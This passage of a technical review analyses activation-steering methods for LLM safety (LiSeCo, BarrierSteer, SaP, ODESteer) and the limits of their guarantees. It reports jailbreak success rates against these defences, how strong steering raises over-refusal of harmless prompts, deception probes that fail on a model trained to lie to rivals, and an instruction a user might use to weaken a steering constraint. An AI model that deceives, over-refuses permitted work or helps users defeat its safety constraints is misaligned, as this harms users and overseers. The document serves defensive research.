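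Concentrating the risk on a few tokens changes very little by itself. If 45 of the 500 tokens carry all of it, with an independent failure chance of 1.11% each, the average is still 0.1% and the chance of at least one failure is 39.5%. Arbuzov and colleagues also hypothesize that the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. That would help much more, because a longer text would then be hardly riskier than a short one. They admit that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their model together. The hypothesis seems plausible for a letter whose tone is set in the first sentence, but less so for a long conversation in which the user can raise a new subject at every turn.

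### The pull of the text so far

One failure can lead to more because the model predicts each token from the text before it. In the training data, English sentences mostly continue in English and rants mostly continue as rants, so a model that has started either will tend to continue it.

This may be why LiSeCo sometimes acts late. When Cheng and Amo Alonso steered from English to Spanish, Llama and Mistral tended to switch immediately after the prompt, but Gemma needed several tokens. After one prompt about flight options, Gemma wrote 13 more words of English about flying from San Francisco to Honolulu, then changed to Spanish mid-sentence. After a prompt from the proceedings of the European Parliament, it wrote about twice as many English words before switching. LiSeCo's constraint applied at the edited layers while Gemma produced all of these words.

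The text can slip back, too. Mistral continued a poem in Spanish, began one sentence with "The sunrise", and finished that sentence in Spanish.

A simple model produces both patterns. Suppose that, under the constraint, the next word is Spanish with probability 10% after an English word and 98% after a Spanish one. The first Spanish word then takes ten words to appear on average, and 12% of texts are still entirely English after 20 words. After the switch, the tendency to continue in the same language helps the steering, and Spanish lasts 50 words on average before an English word appears.

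The existing text may not be causing the delay. Gemma's probes may just be worse, since its steered text often came out in French or Portuguese on unfamiliar prompts. One way to find out would be to edit the prompt's cached keys and values as well. If the delay then disappeared, the unedited prompt would be the likely cause.

Cheng and Amo Alonso also observed that LiSeCo worked less well on prompts that already showed the unwanted attribute, and they describe it as best suited to a "preemptive, rather than retroactive" role. Their toxicity and sentiment experiments used only prompts that were not themselves toxic or negative, so the results don't show how well LiSeCo works when, for example, a user opens with abuse.

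Research on long tasks gives more direct evidence that a model's own mistakes lead to further ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. Gemma 3 12B performed significantly better when it was given only its most recent turns, which contained fewer of its past errors. Prompting models to verify their own work did not fully remove the effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the same research as showing that self-conditioning occurs regardless of model size but disappears when models reason before they answer. The task was a running sum with a dictionary lookup at each step, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for tone or toxicity. Hiding old turns would also work poorly for a chatbot, which needs them to follow the conversation.

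Another remedy would be to let the model revise tokens it has already sampled, which ordinary sampling never does. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) proposes a method that returns to a window of recent tokens and can replace them. Combined with steering, this might remove an early error before the rest of the text builds on it.

### Recovery while the steering continues

Existing text can also prompt a correction. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), models with 7 to 671 billion parameters could correct errors that the researchers had planted in their reasoning. The developers of some of these models had not advertised any training for self-correction.

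Such recoveries can work against steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and mathematical topics while pushing their activations towards an unrelated subject at every generated token. They set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B explained probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

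Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of its steered responses, and in 3.8% of all responses the restart improved the answer. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. In the four smaller models they tested, restarts improved the answer in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. They counted only explicit restarts, so the true recovery rate could be higher.

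They then gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering it. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes restarts both rarer and less successful.

Staying on topic after a restart is harder to explain. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 with no text before them and 30.4 after an on-topic passage. The text the model wrote after its own restarts scored 54.5. By this measure, on-topic context explains roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may help, or that internal mechanisms become active. Selection could also account for some of the difference, since they took the restarts from episodes in which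 the answer had improved but did not select the continuations after the on-topic passage for improvement.

These experiments used a constant push, not a projection into an allowed region, so they don't directly test a method like LiSeCo. They show that an edit applied at every token can change the text at first and still fail to keep it changed. Returning to the user's request was desirable in these experiments, but under a safety constraint it would be harmful if the user had asked for something abusive. McKenzie and colleagues leave steering of this kind to future work. They found that telling the model to get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off-topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. A user who wanted to weaken a safety constraint might try the same instruction.

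### Does it help to repeat the edit at every token?

The constraint doesn't carry over, but it can be enforced again for each new token, as LiSeCo does. This fully restores the layer-local guarantee, so every newly generated token has activations in the allowed region at all the edited layers. The keys and values cached for these tokens are then also computed from allowed activations. Editing the prompt's activations as well would extend this to the rest of the cache, but it could make the model misread the prompt. For example, a customer-service chatbot may need to recognise an insult to respond sensibly.

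Enforcing the constraint at every step does not extend the theorem to the text. Gemma still produced English words when LiSeCo did this. The constraint also applies to each token separately, so it can't rule out a harmful sentence whose tokens each pass the probe. Barrier functions defined on all the text generated so far are meant to close this gap.

Repeated edits can also add up, because the cache already carries the effects of earlier edits when the next one is applied. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) avoids this by changing the cached keys and values only once, after the model has processed the prompt. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) instead proposes steering strongly at first and then letting the strength decay. LiSeCo is less prone to this buildup than constant steering, because it adds nothing if earlier edits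 have already brought an activation into range. However, side effects could still accumulate in directions that the probe doesn't measure.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated steering over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. The paper's own method, CCS, removes from the steering vector whatever varies just as much in texts about other concepts as in texts about the intended one. The table gives the share of replies that an AI judge rated as both fluent and expressing the intended concept.

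| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 93% | 80% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT (activation transport) | 52% | 37% |
| Plain difference of means | 36% | 10% |

The two best methods declined for different reasons. CCS became less fluent, even as the share of replies expressing the concept rose from 95% to 98%. With the system prompt, the text stayed fluent but drifted away from the concept. Plain difference-of-means steering ended in loops of repeated text. The test covered only five concepts. Xenos and colleagues also tuned the steering methods on the first turn, so gentler settings might have declined less over later turns.

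Steering every token may also be unnecessary. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) edited only one to five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, and then let the model continue without steering. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with less damage to the models' general abilities. In one example, steering only the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry" and then refuse a request for drug synthesis instructions. The early edits also influenced how models formatted a final answer after a stretch of reasoning.

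This is compatible with Morise's result, because a single edit can fade from the state at its own layer and still determine a word that the rest of the answer depends on. The mismatch between theorem and behaviour is also the reverse of the one in Gemma's delay. After the first few tokens, no constraint keeps the activations in any region, yet the text often continues as intended.

Zhu and Zhu can't tell whether the effect persists through the cached states or through the words already written. Two further runs could separate these possibilities. The first would keep the steered opening words but recompute the cache without the edit. The second would keep the edited cache but substitute the words the unsteered model would have written. If most of the effect comes through the words, it would make sense to check the opening of a response directly, which requires no access to the activations.

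## Can a controller that acts at every token keep a whole text within bounds?

A constraint that applies to each token separately doesn't account for how the state at one token leads to the state at the next. Control engineers have a standard tool for this, the control barrier function, which keeps a moving system inside a safe set for as long as it runs. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies this tool to language models. Its method, BarrierSteer, treats each token as a time step, so its theorem seems to cover the whole text.

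### Keeping a car away from a wall

Suppose a car has to stay at least 2 metres from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall, the function b = d − 2 is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. A simple controller could wait until b reaches zero and then brake. A barrier condition acts earlier by limiting how fast b may fall:

rate of change of b ≥ −α·b.

With α = 0.5 per second, the car may approach at up to 5 metres per second when it is 12 metres away, at 1 metre per second when it is 4 metres away, and not at all at 2 metres. So b can shrink towards zero but never drop below it. A car that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, a property called forward invariance. If the car starts too close to the wall, the right-hand side is positive and the car has to back away.

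The function b is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available action satisfies the condition. The theorem also requires the dynamics to be known, meaning how each action changes the state. On ice, the brakes don't have their usual effect, so the calculation is wrong. The safe set must be correct too. For example, 2 metres from the wall is too close if a child is standing in front of it. Finally, the controller needs enough control authority, meaning actions strong enough to keep the state in the safe set. A real car can't slow from 30 metres per second to 1 in an instant, so its barrier must account for speed as well as distance.

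### How BarrierSteer learns its barrier

Nobody can write down a formula for harmless activations, so Tran and colleagues learn one from examples. They take 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on safety-trained models, and let each model respond to attack prompts. A classifier labels each complete response safe or unsafe. They then record the activation after layer 20 at every token of the response and give it the same label as the whole response. This yields about 2.75 million labelled activations per model. If a harmful response begins with a harmless sentence, the activations for that sentence are also labelled unsafe.

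LiSeCo's toxicity probes learned whether the text up to the current token is toxic. BarrierSteer's barriers learn something more like whether the finished response will be harmful, which is closer to what an output-level guarantee needs. However, they learn it from responses that the model wrote without steering, so their predictions may not hold when the model is steered.

The barrier consists of four small neural networks, each of which turns an activation into a score. Training pushes all four scores to zero or above on safe activations, and at least one below zero on unsafe ones. A smooth formula combines them:

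B = −(1/κ) · ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + e^(−κb₃) + e^(−κb₄)).

B is always below the lowest of the four scores, by at most 0.014 when κ = 100, so if B is at least zero, all four scores are too. The allowed region is the set of activations with B ≥ 0, and its boundary can be curved, whereas LiSeCo's is flat.

### The edit at each token

Let xₜ be the layer-20 activation at token t. BarrierSteer treats the difference xₜ − xₜ₋₁ as the velocity of the state. If xₜ is inside the allowed region, it makes no edit. Otherwise it looks for the velocity u that is closest to the actual one and satisfies the barrier condition:

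minimise ‖u − (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)‖²

subject to ∇B(xₜ)·u + αB(xₜ) ≥ 0.

Here the gradient ∇B is the direction in which B rises fastest. The method then replaces the activation with xₜ₋₁ + u. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is called a quadratic program, and this one has a closed-form solution:

x′ₜ = xₜ + λ∇B(xₜ), with

λ = max(0, −∇B(xₜ)·(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) − αB(xₜ)) / ‖∇B(xₜ)‖².

(The paper's appendix takes a positive part where it needs a negative one. Taken literally, its formula would make no correction exactly when one is needed.)

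The edit therefore keeps the new token's activation and pushes it along the barrier's gradient, much as LiSeCo pushes along its probe's weight vector. But LiSeCo's target is a fixed score, whereas BarrierSteer's depends on the previous token.

Suppose α = 0.01, the previous activation scores +0.5, and the new one scores −1.0. The move lowers the score by 1.5, but the barrier condition requires the score to rise by at least 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.01, so the corrected activation scores 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51. If both activations score −1.0, the corrected one scores −0.99, still far outside the region.

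| Previous score | New score | After the edit, α = 0.01 | After the edit, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −1.0 | +0.51 | +0.60 |
| −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.99 | −0.90 |
| −3.0 | −1.0 | −1.00 (no change) | −1.00 (no change) |

In the last row, the score is already rising fast enough to satisfy the condition, so BarrierSteer leaves the activation unchanged even though its barrier scores it as unsafe.

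These figures assume that B is linear between the two activations, so that the gradient at the new one gives the change from the old one. They also treat each token as one small time step, although the barrier condition applies to continuous motion. A learned barrier is curved and activations can change a lot between tokens, so the true score after an edit may differ from these figures. Tran and colleagues confirm that a single edit is not guaranteed to bring the activation into the allowed region.

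### The missing dynamics

Under their theorem, B stays at or above zero if it was there before the update. Otherwise, the update multiplies the violation by at most e^(−α). At α = 0.01, the violation shrinks by at least about 1% per token, so halving it could take about 69 tokens.

The proof assumes that the controller alone determines how the state moves. Tran and colleagues set the system's own motion to zero and let the control act directly on the activation. This is like lifting a car off the road and putting it down at any chosen spot. The assumption holds for the current token because the software overwrites the activation.

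The theorem does not restrict where the next token's layer-20 activation lands. A new forward pass computes that activation, and the edit can influence it only through the choice of word, as with LiSeCo. Tran and colleagues describe the difference between successive activations as a local approximation for choosing a correction, and they don't claim that it describes a whole response.

With a flat barrier, the edited activations stay in the region if the first one is there, because whenever a new activation scores below zero, the edit raises its score to at least that of the previous edited one. This would hold even if a random number generator produced the new activations, so the proof doesn't depend on how a language model gets from one token to the next. Forward invariance was informative for the car because its next position follows from its current position and speed, but for BarrierSteer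 it amounts to a guarantee about one layer, which the controller renews at every token.

In their conclusion, Tran and colleagues write that the guarantees depend on accurate barriers and "apply to latent representations rather than providing strict worst-case guarantees for generated text". They add that later layers and decoding can still turn an activation the barrier accepts into unsafe text. A barrier defined on the text itself would avoid this problem.

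Skifstad and colleagues call such barrier methods reactive because, unlike Activation-LQR, these methods don't predict how later layers will change the edit.

### Familiar attacks and an adaptive one

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on 80 harmful behaviours left out of training, using nine kinds of attack they had also used to build the training data. They then tried an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the defended model and was not used in training. The table compares each model without and with BarrierSteer. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but risky-sounding prompts that the model refuses.

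| Model | Familiar attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.7% → 63.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 46.5% → 46.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 55.7% → 55.7% |

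The results on familiar attacks are very good, especially since the harmful requests themselves were new. Against the adaptive attack, protection ranges from nearly complete for Llama to weak for Gemma. The attack's success rate on Gemma also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points. The theorem is the same for all four models, so it can't explain why they differ so much.

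The paper says these figures come from a strength of α = 0.01, but its full results show that this is true only for Qwen, and that the other three models used α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more than without a defence, and 61% on Ministral.

Stronger settings protected some models better but made them much less useful. On Qwen, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 halved the adaptive attack's success rate to 12.7%, but over-refusal rose from 29% to 60% and MMLU fell from 55.7% to 50.2%. At α = 1, the attack succeeded 2.7% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless prompts and scored 37.8% on MMLU. Ministral deteriorated more suddenly. When α rose from 0.1 to 0.2, its over-refusal rose from 21% to 68%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 62.6% to 10.3%.

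On Gemma, the adaptive attack succeeded between 64% and 69% of the time for every α from 0.2 to 1. Weak edits alone probably don't explain this, because larger edits should then have lowered the rate. The attack may produce activations that the barrier wrongly scores as safe, so that no edit takes place whatever the value of α. Alternatively, later layers may turn even a strongly edited activation into a harmful reply. Recording how often the barrier triggered during successful attacks would help distinguish these two explanations.

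For familiar attacks, α hardly matters on Qwen, where the success rate was already down to 0.2% at α = 0.001. The worked example suggests why. When an unsafe activation follows a safe one, nearly all of the correction cancels the drop of 1.5, and α adds only the last 0.01. So in practice BarrierSteer seems to work mainly by holding the score at its earlier level, not by gradually moving the state into the region, which is what the second half of the theorem describes.

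MMLU scores changed little, but Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. The steering itself may not be the cause, because three other steering methods scored between 12% and 13% on the same test, and lowering α to 0.001 didn't help. Something in how the test ran with steering switched on could have caused all four drops.

### Which parts of the method help

BarrierSteer uses its barrier to decide when to intervene and to set the direction and size of the edit. To test these roles separately, Tran and colleagues ran Gemma with a fixed edit that was applied whenever the barrier detected a violation. Familiar attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time when the edit added a fixed steering vector and 12.5% when it removed a fixed direction, compared with 19.5% without a defence and 0% with BarrierSteer. The 0% result therefore depends on adapting the edit, though the comparison may somewhat overstate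 the benefit because they seem to have tried the fixed vector at only one strength.

In tests on Qwen, curved boundaries led to fewer harmful responses than linear ones. The tests used 14 barriers that each covered one category of harm, such as fraud or violence. When the quadratic program enforced all 14 together, 1.8% of responses were harmful with neural-network barriers, which have curved boundaries, and 8.9% with linear ones. With the smooth formula for combining barriers, the figures were 0.9% and 2.9%.

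Tran and colleagues also present the 0.9% as evidence that separately trained barriers combine well, since single barriers left 4.7% of responses harmful on average and the unsteered model produced 22.8%. But κ was 0.01 in this experiment, not 100, which suggests a different explanation. With 14 barriers, the formula gives B = −ln(14)/0.01 ≈ −264 even if all 14 scores are exactly zero. The combined barrier therefore counts as severely violated unless the individual scores are in the hundreds. The experiment also used α = 1, so when the scores are near zero, the edit is meant to raise B by about 264 in a single token.

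The results for other values of κ fit this explanation. At κ = 5, B is at most 0.53 below the lowest score, so it represents the 14 constraints far more accurately than at κ = 0.01. Yet 9.0% of responses were harmful, worse than the average single barrier. The low rate at κ = 0.01 may come from a very strong push rather than from combining the constraints. Testing this would require measuring over-refusal and general ability at κ = 0.01, but the experiment reports only the rate of harmful responses.

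### From whole texts to single tokens: SaP

BarrierSteer's closest predecessor is SaP (Safety Polytope), from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025). A polytope is a region with flat sides, and each side here represents one learned constraint. SaP uses a learned layer to extract features from the activation, then requires several weighted sums of those features to stay below their limits. If the activation at any token violates a constraint, SaP searches for a nearby activation that meets them all.

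Chen and colleagues start from a definition of safety that covers whole texts. They treat writing as a sequence of decisions in which each token may add a penalty, and a model is safe if its expected total penalty, with later penalties counting for less, stays within a limit. They build on a theorem about learning a cautious estimate of the safe set from examples of safe behaviour. That theorem uses averages over complete sequences.

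The method itself learns the polytope from one activation per text, at the last token, and then enforces it at every token while the model writes. An activation in the middle of a sentence can differ systematically from one at the end of a finished text. The theorem's conclusion also doesn't carry over to the method, because a single activation is not an average over complete texts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their work lacks a rigorous theory. In practice, the search also runs for only a few steps, so unlike LiSeCo's formula, it doesn't guarantee that the edited activation meets the constraints.

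In the original tests, SaP cut the average success of nine attacks from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama-2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B, with almost no change in MMLU. When Tran and colleagues reran it, SaP gave much less protection on two of these models, with attack success at 6.9% on Llama (6.1% without a defence) and 23.9% on Ministral. They tested only on harmful behaviours absent from training, and suggest that the earlier tests included some overlap. If so, part of SaP's original success came from being tested on behaviours it had been trained on. Overlap can't fully explain the different results, because SaP did better on Qwen in the rerun, with attack success at 5.4%.

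Chen and colleagues also found that a more accurate classifier need not steer better. An ordinary neural network correctly classified 97.3% of the Llama test examples, compared with 91.2% for the polytope, but steering with the polytope stopped more attacks. They observed that SaP often made Ministral's replies to attacks incoherent. Attack success rates don't measure this, since an incoherent reply counts as a successful defence, and neither does MMLU, because its questions contain no attacks. BarrierSteer's low attack success rates may also partly reflect incoherent replies.

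SaP's search is slower than BarrierSteer's formula. On Qwen, the search took 191 milliseconds per steered token and the formula took 2.4. Generating a set of responses took 35 seconds without steering, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

### A barrier in a third kind of time: ODESteer

*ODESTEER* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses barrier functions, but its time variable measures progress through the current edit, not tokens or layers. The method moves one activation at one layer in the direction that raises a learned score fastest, updating the direction as it goes. The score compares how likely the activation is among desired examples and among undesired ones. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes the activation's path, which the method follows in ten small steps.

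The method's forward invariance means that once the path enters the desirable region, it stays there until the edit is complete. The score always rises along the path, so once it reaches zero, it doesn't fall below zero again. The method's ten finite steps only approximate this. The property applies to a single edit at a single token, and it ends before the next layer runs.

The paper's theorem also states that every path eventually reaches the region, which doesn't follow from its assumption that the score keeps rising. A score could go from −1 to −0.75 to −0.625 and so on, rising forever without passing −0.5. In any case, the edit stops after a fixed time T, whatever the score is by then. Because the path has constant speed, T is the length of the path, for example 4 to 6 for Llama-3.1-8B. So ODESteer steers by a fixed distance along a curve, which doesn't guarantee any particular score.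 However, Zhao and colleagues checked 100 undesired activations and found the score rose steadily along every path.

ODESteer worked well in the paper's tests, and comparisons with simpler versions show where the gains came from. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first score is higher when answers are both truthful and informative, and the second is the average toxicity of continuations.

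| Method | Truthful and informative | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 45.0% | 0.226 |
| Linear score, one step | 54.4% | 0.185 |
| ODESteer's score, one step | 62.1% | 0.123 |
| ODESteer's score, ten steps | 63.2% | 0.116 |

Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one improved results substantially. Following the path in ten steps instead of one added little, although the differential equation describes this part of the method. Zhao and colleagues also show that older steering methods fit their framework, since any score minus a threshold can serve as a barrier. Therefore, using a "barrier function" doesn't by itself mean that a method controls anything over time.

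### Feedback from the outcome itself

BarrierSteer, SaP and ODESteer base their corrections on a learned score of the activation. The robot controller in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* instead compares the measured height or speed of the robot's arm with a setpoint at every time step, and adjusts the activations of ten selected neurons. If an edit has no effect on the movement, the controller can detect the remaining error at the next step.

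Even with direct measurement, the arm didn't reach its target speed of 30 centimetres per second. Across four sets of simulated tasks, it averaged 11 to 18 centimetres per second both without steering and with a PID controller. Its average height hardly changed either. The robot succeeded on 72.5% of tasks with the controller and 71.4% without steering, but preserving the success rate is less impressive if the controller barely altered the movement. The effect was clearer on another benchmark, where average speed rose from 16.9 centimetres per second to 18.9 with PID control and 21.4 with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The robot also completed more tasks with either controller than without steering.

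The chosen neurons may have too little effect on the arm's speed. On the four sets of simulated tasks, even the strongest fixed edit produced average speeds of only 10 to 15 centimetres per second, and the robot then completed fewer than 2% of its tasks. These averages include pauses while the robot grasps objects, so the arm sometimes moved faster. BarrierSteer, by contrast, can move an activation any distance but does not measure the resulting text.

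## When does the probe stop measuring what it was trained to measure?

Without a direct measurement of the text, LiSeCo, SaP and BarrierSteer depend on their learned scores being right.

LiSeCo's probes are accurate on text similar to their training data. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained them on 80% of each labelled dataset and tested them on the other 20%. In the middle layers, accuracy was about 90% for toxicity, above 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for telling English from Spanish. But the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts and were complete, and the activations were unsteered. In use, users bring new prompts and topics, the probe reads text that the model is still writing, and steering alters the activations that the probe reads.

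### New prompts and topics

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested how unfamiliar prompts affect steering from English to Spanish. They trained the probes on sentences from Wikinews, Wikivoyage and Wikibooks, then steered continuations of 100 English texts from each of three other sources. The table gives the average probability that a separate language classifier assigned to Spanish.

| Source of the prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
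|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Llama and Mistral still scored well, while Gemma fell from 0.913 to 0.287 on code. The code results are hard to interpret because most programming languages take their keywords from English, so a program with Spanish comments is still partly English. But that can't explain Gemma's 0.607 on parliamentary proceedings. Gemma's lapses into French or Portuguese suggest that, as Michaelov and colleagues suspected, the "Spanish" side of the probe's boundary includes other languages too. Later layers may also contribute, since the test scores the text and not the probes. Running the probes on labelled English and Spanish poems would help separate the two causes.

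Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that LiSeCo's theoretical guarantees hold in-distribution, meaning on data like the training data. Strictly, the theorem holds regardless of the data, and only the match between the allowed region and Spanish depends on it.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) evaluates probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three of the five deception probes scored 1.000 on held-out examples of the training kind. The best probe still scored 0.992 on a test that kept the training format, in which only the system prompt distinguishes honest from deceptive cases. In role-playing scenarios, where the answers also differed, the best score was 0.706. For probes that detect high-stakes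 situations, AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28 between synthetic prompts and real conversations. Bajwa and Poesio note that a similar deception probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had reached 0.964 on the role-playing test, so the drop may be smaller in larger models.

Bajwa and Poesio recount that Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers in 2023 to read from activations whether a statement was true, and that Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes failed on simple negations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes also struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations, which are common in deployed chatbots.

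Probes for some attributes transfer better. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon often worked on others, although accuracy was on average 7% to 14% higher on the phenomenon they were trained on, depending on where in the sentence the probe read. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes of a model's ability to answer questions generalised reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently across domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics. Transfer therefore has to be measured for each attribute and each kind of text.

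High accuracy in training doesn't show which attribute a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A "truth" probe fitted on ally conversations then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival ones, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. The true bit was still readable, since a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

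This is a toy case in which the prompt states the bit outright, but the ambiguity is general. If every toxic comment in a training set is also informal, the labels don't distinguish a probe for toxicity from a probe for informality, and the difference appears only on text such as a polite threat.

### From finished texts to unfinished ones

LiSeCo trains its probes on the last token of a finished text but applies them to every token the model generates. The text "You are such a" contains no insult yet, but the next word could be "star" or "moron". A controller needs a probe that predicts toxicity before it appears, as Lemma C.1 requires, not just one that detects it.

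Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of probe in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*. They cut responses from four reasoning models after each sentence and let the model finish each fragment ten times. They then measured the probability that a fragment would lead to a given behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request, by counting how often the completions showed it. Small differences in wording could change this probability a lot. In one example, a response that opened with "Okay, so I need to" led to compliance 70% of the time, compared with 40% for one that opened with "Alright, so I need to".

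Linear probes trained on these probabilities predicted the more likely behaviour with 64% to 91% accuracy. Probes of the same type trained only on final answers did significantly worse for all six behaviours tested. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning, as one would expect, because by then the text contains more of the behaviour.

This second shift looks repairable by training the probe on unfinished texts labeled by how they turn out. BarrierSteer does this with less compute by giving every token the label of its whole response. But the same opening can lead to different responses, so a label from just one is noisy. Sampling ten continuations gives a better estimate but takes ten times the compute. Both kinds of label also reflect how the unsteered model would continue, which steering is supposed to change.

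### What a passing score means after steering

The third shift is the hardest to avoid, because the method itself causes it. Suppose 5 of every 100 activations are bad, meaning they lead to toxic text. The probe catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, which is roughly what 90% accuracy on balanced data would suggest. Out of 100 activations, it flags on average 4.5 bad ones and 9.5 good ones, 14 in all, and misses the other 0.5 bad ones.

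Before steering, a passing score is informative, because only 0.5 of the 86 activations that pass are bad, or about 0.6%. The method then moves the 14 flagged activations into the allowed region, so all 100 pass. The 0.6% rate can't be assumed to hold for all 100, because it comes from activations that passed without steering, while the other 14 pass because the method set their scores.

| What the edit does to the 14 flagged activations | Share the probe passes | True share of bad activations |
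|---|---|---|
| Repairs all the bad ones and spoils none | 100% | 0.5% |
| Changes their scores and nothing else | 100% | 5% |
| Leaves or makes all of them bad | 100% | 14.5% |

The probe's reading is the same in all three rows, so one has to examine the text to find out which row applies. The bottom row is an extreme case, but damage to good activations is a real risk because about two-thirds of the flagged activations were already good.

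When steering adds the same vector everywhere, the readings keep some information because the differences between activations survive. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards five behaviours, such as sycophancy, and checked whether an activation's position along the steering direction predicted success on that example. It did for multiple-choice questions, as long as the training examples had separated cleanly. For open-ended answers, the results were inconsistent across behaviours, models and choices of training token. LiSeCo would leave even less information, because all the activations whose score it lowers end at the same score.

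Even when a probe's reading can't confirm that an edit worked, the probe can still help choose which layer to steer. Hundia and colleagues tried only the three layers where the training examples separated most cleanly, and recovered a median of 90% to 100% of the best achievable gain in open-ended answers.

Some researchers use such readings as evidence of success. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports a linear classifier's scores on the steered activations as an additional measure. The classifier reads the activations at the last layer, after the model has written its response, which is less circular than reading them at the edited layer. However, the residual stream can carry an edit to the last layer without changing what the model writes, so these scores should be read alongside the text.

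### Reading an attribute and causing it

An attribute is readable from a direction if activations with and without the attribute differ along that direction. The direction is causal if moving an activation along it changes the attribute in the text. Training a probe tests only whether the attribute is readable, so moving an activation along the probe's direction can change the probe's reading without changing the attribute in the text.

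The difference between what a probe measures and what later layers use is especially important when steering makes the smallest edit that crosses the probe's boundary. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Later layers use the first to set how hostile the next words will be. The second records how many swear words the text already contains, and later layers ignore it. Toxic texts average (1, 1) and civil ones (0, 0), but within each group the first coordinate's standard deviation is three times the second's, because the first reflects other things too. If the two vary independently within each group, the best linear probe weights each coordinate by the difference in averages divided by the variance, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 9. With weights of 1 and 9, the average toxic text scores 10 and the average civil one scores 0, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 5.

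The smallest edit from (1, 1) to the boundary ends at about (0.94, 0.45). This halves the score but lowers the first coordinate, the only one that affects the text, by 6%. An edit along the difference between the two averages reaches the same boundary at (0.5, 0.5). It is 28% longer but changes the first coordinate eight times as much. LiSeCo minimises the length of the edit to preserve the text, and in a case like this the edit also preserves most of what it was meant to change.

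Real models show a similar pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a series of directions with the formula

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ measures how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that takes full account of this variation, as a good probe does. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δμ, the usual steering vector. They compared all directions at the same side effect, meaning the same average change in the model's predictions on neutral text, so that no direction could win merely by pushing harder.

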